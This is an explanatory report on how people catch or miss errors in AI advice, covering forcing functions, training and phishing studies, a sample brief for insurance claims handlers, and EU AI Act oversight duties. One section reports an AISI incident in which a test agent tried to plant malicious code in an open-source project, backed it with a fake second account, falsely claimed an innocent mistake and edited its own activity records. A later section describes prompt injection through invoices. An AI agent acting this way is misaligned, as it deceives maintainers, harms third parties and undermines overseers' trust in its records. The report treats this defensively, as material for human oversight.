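A cognitive forcing function is a measure that makes people think analytically. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. Some versions ask people to decide before the advice appears, so their first impression can't come from the AI. Others only delay the advice or show it on request.

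Kokje and colleagues tested newer versions in three face-matching experiments. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often. Each experiment compared a different routine with showing the AI's output from the start:

| Routine | How it affected reliance |
|---|---|
| People could ask for the AI's verdict | They followed the verdict more when they had asked for it |
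| People could ask for a similarity score | They followed the AI less, including when it was wrong |
| People decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed | They were less likely to follow it |

None of the routines significantly changed overall performance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that such routines can reduce overreliance but also lead people to rely too little on correct advice. People using them therefore seem to act more like the suspicious reviewer in the earlier table than the one with better judgement. The first result is also hard to interpret, because people may have asked for the verdict mostly when they had no firm opinion.

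With an AI this accurate, a rise of only 1.6 percentage points in underreliance would cancel the benefit of a 20-point fall in overreliance.

Among physicians, whether AI gives its opinion first or second seems to matter less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources in either order. In Xu and colleagues' skin-diagnosis experiment, final accuracy was about the same either way.

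Already knowing the right answer only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with an LLM. Their accuracy was 70.8% unaided and 82.6% with help. Physicians whose unaided answer was right kept it only 64.6% of the time when the LLM was wrong, and those whose answer was wrong took the LLM's correct advice 64.3% of the time. Their accuracy therefore rose mainly because good advice was more common than bad.

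Deciding first also takes time, because a person has to do the whole task before she gets any help. It makes most sense where she would have to study the case anyway, as a radiologist does, and least where the organisation bought the system so that staff would not have to read every file.

### Combining independent judgements

In another routine, the people who judge a case never see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

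The researchers compared this routine with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, covering medical images, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The data included more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The routine was more accurate on all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points when the results were pooled. But the researchers simulated the routine by pairing decisions that people had made without AI, so the result doesn't show how tiebreakers would behave if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

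Despite its higher average accuracy, the routine has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to catch AI errors. It was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, though 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Its average was higher because the AI was right 77% of the time.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's errors are independent. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if the first person disagrees with the AI and the second person does too, so the chance of a right answer is *p*². When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong, so the chance of a right answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If the AI is right with probability *a*:

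final accuracy = *a*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *a*)*p*²

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the routine's final accuracy is 82.6%, better than either alone. But the routine corrects only 49% of the AI's errors, whereas one person who never saw the AI's answer would get 70% of those cases right. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the routine's final accuracy would be 88.9%, worse than the AI alone.

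In the real data, people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, while people who received ordinary advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of such cases. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it in 71% of disagreements, while people who received ordinary advice followed it in only 34%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice fail to tell good advice from bad and follow advice too little overall.

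The routine also takes more staff time. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. If each judgement takes two minutes, 200 cases would need an extra 88 to 196 minutes. It makes sense to use the most skilled staff as tiebreakers, since they see only the disputed cases. When the first person was a weak performer, a strong tiebreaker made the result 17 points more accurate than ordinary advice did, while a weak tiebreaker made it one point less accurate.

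An organisation could keep the independent judgements but change what happens when they differ. Whenever the first person and the AI disagree about refusing benefits, a second person could contact the claimant and check the records before deciding, and so have more evidence than the first person had. This would still miss cases in which the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

### Time pressure and workload

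These measures all assume that people have time to act on them. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested this assumption with 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants decided first, then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

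People under time pressure took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 in the other conditions, even though they could have used the full 30. They were less accurate, accepted less of the good advice and resisted less of the bad advice. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant in the regression models, but it suggests that making people decide first won't help much if they rush both decisions. Threatening people with a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong answer didn't help either, and those without an explanation resisted bad advice slightly less often.

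Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of them. The rate was about 7% with or without time pressure, but under time pressure the changed estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong could be much higher. The experts changed a wrong judgement to a correct one in only 29 cases.

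Tired staff may also skip an optional tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) briefly describes a trial in which emergency doctors used an AI tool less as their shifts went on. This is a particular problem for warnings that appear only when someone opens the AI's panel, as the planned traffic light did. In that trial, physicians had about twelve minutes per case. A doctor with three minutes may see the red light but have no time to find out what is wrong.

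## Does training make people better at catching errors?

Training can make people better at catching errors, but the best evidence is for narrow skills practised on examples. There is much less evidence that general courses about AI help people reject wrong outputs.

A course can teach people about AI, make them trust it less, or help them catch more of its errors, and researchers often treat these outcomes as the same. A clerk may learn that language models invent facts and still miss an invented date in a letter. She may also become so wary that she rejects correct letters. To find out whether a course improves detection, researchers have to measure how often people accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output, and compare people who took the course with similar people who didn't.

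### Courses about AI

Many studies measure only knowledge. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 605 American participants interactive tutorials on topics such as fairness and language models, while others read the same material in a PDF or received no tutorial. All participants answered questions about realistic AI failures, such as a recruiting tool that ranked women lower, identifying the problem and choosing a remedy for each.

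People who used the interactive tutorials improved on three of the four topics, but some scores on the language models topic fell in every group. People without a tutorial also improved on some topics, and the three groups did not differ significantly after adjustment for earlier scores. The study is therefore weak evidence even that the tutorials increased knowledge, and participants did not have to find errors in an AI's output.

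Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, also measured behaviour. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or to use LLMimic, a tutorial in which the learner plays a language model in training. The learner predicts the next word of a text, imitates sample answers and picks the response a human rater would prefer. Each participant then dealt with an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no specific cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

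LLMimic users rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 versus 51.4 out of 70). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, but LLMimic users had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted. If an agent would otherwise persuade half the people it talks to, that reduction would bring the share down to about 37%. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

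LLMimic may have made people more reluctant in general without improving their judgement. The agents persuaded fewer LLMimic users in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation, which the researchers had classed as ethical. Among people who paid, LLMimic users gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, compared with $62.54) and less to the agent without a cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). This difference may not reflect better judgement, because the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the people who paid may have differed between the groups in other ways. LLMimic also taught people about emotional appeals and other persuasion techniques, so its effect may not come from understanding how models work.

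A French classroom study came closer to the task of checking AI output. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, observed 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 (typically aged 13 to 15) solving six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also practised judging a chatbot's answers on unrelated tasks. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts omitted important information, so the chatbot's answers to them tended to be vague or incomplete.

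| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt as suggested | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete prompt as suggested | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who attended the workshop were much more likely to ask a follow-up question when they needed one. They also seem to have become more selective about prompts, since the gap between the groups was larger for bad prompts than for good ones, but that difference could be chance. Their final answers were modestly better. Pupils' self-reports, whether about AI or about how they monitor their own thinking, did not reliably predict how they behaved.

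These results are encouraging for such a short workshop, but the researchers assigned whole classes to it rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed from the start. A test after two days is also weak evidence of any effect in the following term.

### Physicians with twenty hours of training

Wrong advice can still mislead people after a long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial by the team that later tested the traffic light. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from the older ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in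 three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians and gave the other 22 error-free recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

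The averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors, which appeared in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians who received wrong advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). However, some of them may not have read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

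The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians given the same faulty advice might have scored 60%, or the same 73.3%. The trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists a different aim, which was to measure how much automation bias physicians show and what patterns it follows.

The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because the comparison group received correct advice. A physician given a wrong recommendation loses the help of a correct one, and she may also abandon a diagnosis she would have made on her own. Only the second loss is a failure to resist the AI. The trial would have needed a group without ChatGPT to separate the two.

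A companion trial suggests that much of the loss could come from the lack of correct AI help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians worked through up to six cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. They scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, and took about ten minutes per case either way. In the trial with planted errors, physicians scored roughly 62% for their reasoning on the faulty cases, on the same assumption as before. If they would have scored in the forties without AI, the wrong advice may have done little harm. This is only a possibility, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

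According to the abstract of the companion trial, its result underscores "the critical need for AI education". But both groups in this trial also had the training, so the result shows the value of the model, not the course. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they evidently rejected or overlooked some good advice. A course that taught them only to be more suspicious might have lowered their scores.

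The trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points after adjustment, more than physicians gained from a language model in an earlier trial. For that trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited physicians by medical specialty and not for their AI training. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training might explain part of the contrast between the trials, but Goh's physicians had much less room to improve, since the Pakistani physicians scored only 42.6% without the model.

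A better trial would randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test, and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. It would also have to be larger, with about 390 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%. The 22 physicians who received planted errors made at most 66 such decisions in total.

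Hospitals can also combine training with other measures, since the traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* helped physicians who were already trained.

### Practice on a system that fails

An older experiment did compare people who had practised with a faulty system and people who hadn't. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

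The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During practice, half the students had an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told these students after each round how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid first worked correctly nine times, later missed two faults, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

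| What the student did in the test | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Ordered the wrong repair after the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first missed alarm. The groups were tiny (80% probably means eight people out of ten), but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. By the second missed alarm, they did almost as well as the others, presumably because they had learned from the first. If an office relies on this kind of learning, its first customers are harmed by the errors employees miss before they learn.

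Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. If the same is true of office work, a claims handler who practises on summaries with false statements may get no better at noticing omissions, so her training would need examples of both.

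Checking more of the evidence helped, though not always. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, while those who followed it had looked at 49%. But a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They needed help interpreting the readings, which a lesson on the importance of checking would not have given them.

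Practice can help people catch errors, but it does not eliminate automation bias. About a fifth of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is right if "prevented" means eliminated.

The students probably needed feedback to learn from their practice, just as people learned to discount the always-wrong chatbot only when they saw the correct answers. But being corrected is not enough. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged items more accurately while they could talk to an AI that corrected their mistakes. From one session to the next, however, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on items they judged alone after talking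 to the AI, compared with 3.5 points on items they judged beforehand. The researchers suspect short-term dependence or fatigue. People who expect the AI to correct them have little reason to learn to find errors themselves. A trainer could avoid this by having them commit to an answer before showing them the correct one.

### Learning to recognise synthetic faces

Researchers have also tried to teach people to recognise deepfakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports an experiment with 280 people. Some saw examples of synthetic faces, some received advice on telltale flaws, some received the advice with reminders, and the rest received no help. Average accuracy was 59.7% without help, 60.5% with examples, 64.2% with advice and 64.3% with advice and reminders. None of these improvements was statistically significant, but with only 61 to 82 people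 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Participants with help recognised more of the fakes, but they also mistook more real faces for fakes, which the average does not show. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from being more suspicious of the images in general. A bank that trained its staff this way would stop more impostors but turn away more real customers.

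A newer experiment had better results. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, first examined 500 real and 500 synthetic faces for visible flaws and found that the flaws depend heavily on the program that made the image. More than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 had overly smooth skin, but none had misshapen or extra teeth. StyleGAN3, an older program, often produced bad teeth and also left tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns on the skin that are visible only under magnification. In GPT-5 images, the researchers saw no bad teeth and only occasional overly smooth skin.

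They then trained people on these flaws and tested them in an experiment with 524 participants. Accuracy improved significantly in most conditions. It generally improved more when people learned the flaws of the program whose images they would see. Five months later, 342 participants took another test, and their accuracy had not declined significantly.

That durability is unusual and deserves some weight, although a third of the participants did not return and may have been the ones who forgot most. A bank employee also has a harder problem than the participants did, because she doesn't know which program a fraudster used. If she has learned to look for bad teeth, she may trust a fake from a newer program that draws perfect teeth. The skill can become obsolete even if she remembers all of it, so the bank would have to update the course whenever the programs change. For important decisions,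 calling the customer back on a known number is safer, because that check doesn't depend on flaws in the picture.

### Phishing training at a large hospital

The nearest large-scale evidence from ordinary workplaces comes from training against phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get people to click on a harmful link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, in which 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

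The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in the email landed on a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about that email, as text or as interactive questions. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The subject of the email made a much larger difference:

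| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

If a fraudster sent the vacation email to 1,000 trained employees, about 300 would click. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked on at least one simulated email, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven clicked on the eighth. An organisation that tests its staff once and trains only those who fail will therefore miss many people who need training.

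The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, and a typical email caught about one recipient in ten. The average of 1.7 points therefore includes many employees who had not seen it, and the effect on those who had may have been larger. But more than half of the visits to the page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of cases.

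People who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were given one but didn't finish it. The training may have worked, or conscientious people may have been more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues cautiously favour the first explanation because people who finished a page of plain text showed no such benefit. But an interactive session is harder to finish, so those who did may have been especially conscientious. The more text pages people completed, the more likely they were to click, but this may only be because they had to keep clicking to see more pages.

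The hospital also required every employee to take an online security course once a year. Employees who had completed it within the past month were as likely to click as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. This suggests that the course did little to stop people clicking in the first place. A benefit that lasted all year would produce the same result, but earlier research makes that unlikely. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training, but the gain disappeared within four to five months, and in one study after a month.

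Other workplace trials are no more favourable. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees at one company for 15 months and found that training pages of this kind could even make people more likely to fall for phishing, although the same employees were useful for reporting it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) links susceptibility more to inattention than to ignorance, and warns that training can make people overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, trained employees in the 2024 study did no better than those who only received an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. This suggests the training worked mainly as a reminder.

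### How far phishing resembles AI errors

The hospital study is stronger evidence against a web page that people close after ten seconds than against training in general, and it doesn't show that twenty hours of supervised instruction would fail. Reading email is also incidental to a nurse's work, while checking AI output is some employees' main task. The study is more relevant to someone who has to approve an agent's actions while doing another job, since she is also likely to be thinking about something else.

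Spotting phishing may also be easier to teach. Many fraudulent emails come from an address that doesn't belong to the supposed sender, so a single rule can catch a lot of them. A caseworker has no such rule for noticing that a benefits system has attached the wrong person's wages to a file. She needs the payslips and has to know how the agency calculates the benefit. Training in her own subject might therefore help her more than a course on AI, as it apparently did for the clinicians trained in wound care.

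However, an ordinary AI error, unlike a phishing email, has no author trying to get it past the reviewer. The phishing results apply most directly to forged messages and tampered inputs, where the fraudster can study what employees have learned to look for and avoid it.

Phishing trials also measure only one kind of error. They count clicks on fraudulent links but usually not the genuine emails that employees ignore or delete, so an employee who never clicked on anything would get a perfect score.

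An organisation can still use this method to test its own training. It could train a randomly chosen half of its staff in spring and the other half in autumn. Over the summer, it could plant errors among correct outputs in everyone's work, with a safeguard to remove them before they reach a customer. Comparing the two halves would show whether the course reduced overreliance and whether it increased underreliance. A second round of planted errors before the autumn course would show how much of the effect had faded. Attendance records may help the organisation show that it has met a legal duty to support AI literacy, but they don't measure either effect.

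## What does an employee who works with AI need to know?

An employee who checks AI output mostly needs facts about the particular system she uses. Knowing that language models invent things is useful, but it doesn't help a claims handler decide which of today's 40 recommendations to check. The seven facts in the table would help her more. The evidence is about individual facts in the table, and much of it comes from other settings, so the list as a whole is a proposal.

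| What she needs to know | What it lets her notice | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | A case outside its purpose | Reasoning |
| Which information it never sees | A fact that could change the answer | Evidence from one workplace, without an experiment |
| Its error rate on cases like these | Which outputs deserve a closer look | An experiment |
| Its typical failures | Where in an output to look for a fault | Experiments on practice with examples, not on reading a list |
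| How to check an output independently | Whether this output is wrong | Experiments showing that people use easy checks |
| When to stop | A fault that may affect many cases | Reasoning |
| Who has authority to override it | Nothing, but it lets her act on what she notices | Case studies |

An employee needs a written statement of what a system is for, because software often produces an answer even when the case doesn't suit it. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a system's "intended purpose" to include the context and conditions of use. If a hospital uses a tool intended for adults' X-rays on a child, the result may look the same on the screen as any other.

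The best evidence that it helps employees to know what information a system doesn't use comes from the hotline workers in Pennsylvania. They had heard allegations that the tool did not use, and they overrode many wrong scores, though the allegations may not be why. Still, an employee who knows that a tool doesn't use photographs has a reason to look at them.

The evidence on error rates is more direct, since seeing the AI's record on similar cases improved people's decisions in *Beyond Confidence Scores*.

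A written list of typical failures is probably not enough. Practice helped the engineering students only with the kind of failure they had practised on, so an employer should let staff practise on examples of each kind on the list.

A check is independent if it uses a source that the system neither read nor wrote. It also has to be quick, because the maze experiments suggest that people tend to skip slow checks. The employee also has to know how to interpret what she finds.

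A brief can also state who has authority to override the system, but this helps little if managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service.

### A one-page brief for a claims handler

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool that recommends whether to pay or refuse claims for water damage. Each handler receives about 40 recommendations a day, 30 on burst pipes and ten on slow leaks. The insurer could give her this invented page:

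| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Household water-damage claims up to €5,000. Don't use it for floods, businesses or suspected fraud. |
| What does it never see? | Photographs, plumbers' reports and notes of phone calls. |
| How often is it wrong? | In last quarter's random sample, 9 times in 300 on burst pipes and 15 times in 100 on slow leaks. |
| How does it usually fail? | It counts the reporting deadline from the day a leak began. The policy counts from the day the customer found it. |
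| How do you check? | Open the plumber's report and the photographs before reading the tool's reasons. Compare the cause and the dates with the policy. This takes about three minutes. Check every slow leak and one burst pipe in ten, which the software picks at random. |
| When do you stop? | After five wrong slow-leak recommendations in a day. Stop at once if an output concerns another customer, or if a document contains instructions to the tool. Leave the file as it is and call the duty manager. |
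| Who decides? | You can overrule any recommendation without approval. The duty manager can switch the tool off for everyone. |

To measure the error rates, experienced staff would have to decide 400 past claims again without seeing the tool's answers. The overall rate of 6% (24 errors in 400) doesn't show that the tool is wrong five times as often on slow leaks as on burst pipes. The slow-leak rate is itself a rough estimate because it is based on only 100 claims, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

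Checking ten slow leaks and three burst pipes would take the handler about 39 minutes a day. She would come across one error for every 20 minutes spent on slow leaks and one for every 100 minutes spent on burst pipes, so it makes sense to concentrate on slow leaks. But the 27 burst-pipe claims she doesn't check still contain an average of 0.8 errors a day, and the insurer has to decide whether it can accept that. The random checks at least give it a chance to find out if the error rate rises.

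The stopping rule also has to allow for a normal number of errors. If 15% of slow-leak recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, a handler who gets ten recommendations a day would see four or more wrong ones on about 5% of days, and five or more on about 1%, even if nothing had changed. A threshold of five therefore means about two false alarms a year for each handler, or about 100 a year for a team of 50, so a large insurer would do better to count errors across the whole team.

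### An error that the brief exposes and one that it doesn't

A customer claims €3,200 for a rotten kitchen floor. The tool recommends refusing the claim because the leak began in January and she reported it on 5 June, long after the policy's 30-day deadline. The reasoning looks convincing, and both dates are correct.

The handler checks the claim because it concerns a slow leak. She knows that the tool often miscounts the deadline and never reads the plumber's report, so she opens the report. The pipe ran behind the kitchen units, and nobody could have seen the leak until the floor gave way on 2 June. The customer reported it three days later, so the handler overrules the tool and pays the claim.

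The next claim is for a burst pipe. The tool recommends refusing it because the customer's policy lapsed on 1 March, two days before the pipe burst. She had paid on time, but the payments department credited her money to someone else's account.

The brief doesn't help the handler here, because the tool is usually right about burst pipes and lapsed policies are not among its known failures. Even if the software had picked this claim for a random check, the handler would probably not have found the error. The plumber's report and the photographs would have shown a real burst pipe, and the policy database would have seemed to confirm the lapse because it held the same false record the tool had used.

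The customer could prove the error with a bank statement if she learns why the insurer refused her claim. The insurer could then add a line to the brief telling handlers to confirm a missed payment before refusing a claim because of it. But a one-page brief can't cover every possible mistake, and handlers who learn to look for the listed ones may pay less attention to others.

### The maintainer who refused malicious code

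Unlike the claims tool, which only gives advice, an AI agent can also take actions, some of which affect people outside the organisation that runs it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was giving agents hacking puzzles to solve. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while pursuing its task. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but people called maintainers decide which to accept, and one of them caught the malicious code and refused it.

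The maintainer could see a proposed change from an unfamiliar account and some odd behaviour around it, but not the agent's instructions or plans. AISI's technical report, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, describes a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. The news site DHInsights adds that after a reviewer publicly flagged the code as malware, the agent claimed it had made an innocent mistake and kept pressing for approval. Scientific American also reports the pressure and the refusal to approve the change. The agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, though it is unclear whether the maintainer noticed.

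Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. New contributors appear all the time, colleagues vouch for each other, and people make mistakes. But the maintainer had no reason to rely on the second account's endorsement unless they could confirm that a real, independent person had written it.

The maintainer could examine the code itself, so there was also no need to decide who was behind the accounts, or whether it was a person or an AI. An office worker can often check a request directly too. If a message asks her to change a supplier's bank details, she can call the supplier on a number she already has, however believable the sender seems.

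A single refusal cannot show how often people would catch such an attempt. Maintainers review code regularly, whereas most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. Some agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe they could not solve the puzzle within the rules. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

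### Warning signs in an agent's work

An employee who supervises an AI agent can watch for five warning signs. The AISI case supports three of them: actions outside the task, identities that nobody can confirm, and instructions planted in material that an AI reads. In this report, the other two are based on reasoning alone: unexplained requests for access and reports of work that the records don't support.

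An employee needs to know the limits of an AI agent's task to recognise when the agent goes beyond them. For example, an insurer's agent assigned to collect missing documents from customers might also start changing their addresses. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people, partly because it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. An employer should therefore write down what the agent may change and whom it may contact.

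**Unexplained requests for access.** The same agent might ask for permission to read the personnel files. It may only be looking for a letter template, but the employee should be able to name the step of the task that requires access. If she can't, she should refuse, since she can grant permission later.

An AI agent may follow **instructions it finds in a document or web page**, a problem security specialists call prompt injection. For example, an agent that reads a repair company's invoice might propose paying a new bank account because the invoice contains an instruction to do so. In the AISI case, an agent tried to plant such instructions where other AI systems might follow them. An agent should take facts from an invoice, such as the amount, but not orders. The instructions may be invisible on the page, in which case the employee sees only that the agent changed course after reading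 it.

An AI agent may pass on a request from "the regional manager", or a stranger may write to the agent under that title. A second message supporting the first doesn't confirm who sent it, because the same sender may have written both. The employee should confirm the request by contacting the manager through the company directory.

**An agent may report work that the records don't support.** If it reports that it phoned three plumbers, the phone system should show three calls. The employee needs a record that the agent cannot alter, because an activity list that the agent can rewrite is weak evidence of what it did. The agent in the AISI case edited its own earlier activity.

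Any of these signs may be harmless, but one is enough reason to pause the agent and keep its records. Asking the agent to explain its behaviour is a poor substitute for those records, because its explanation can leave out the real cause.

People cannot be the only safeguard, because they may never see the relevant action. AISI's agents began unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and staff did not discover it until 28 July, after security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

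### What EU law requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, such as an employer that uses it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, and postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Those three apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

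| Article | Duty concerning staff | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | Since 2 February 2025, in its current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers must give deployers clear instructions for use | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | From the same dates |
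| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From the same dates |

The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. The later one applies to systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU laws on product safety. An insurer needs to check its claims tool's purpose against these lists before deciding whether the tool is high-risk.

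The instructions for a high-risk system would supply much of the content for a brief. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data and how well the system performs for specific groups. But the accuracy figures come from the provider's tests, so the employer still has to measure the error rate on its own cases. The provider also addresses the instructions to the employer, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to turn them into a page that a claims handler would read.

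The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The text requires an independent check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

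It will be hard to tell whether an employer has met these standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to define how well overseers must recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits. Planting errors in the work they review would test this more directly than asking whether they are aware of the risk.

Article 26 puts the remaining duties on the employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. When something goes wrong, employers' duties include suspending a system that they have reason to think presents a risk. EU countries can give workers more protection than the Act does, by law or through collective agreements.

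The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In the preamble to the adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the date would have risked much higher costs. The EU's data protection bodies had asked them to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

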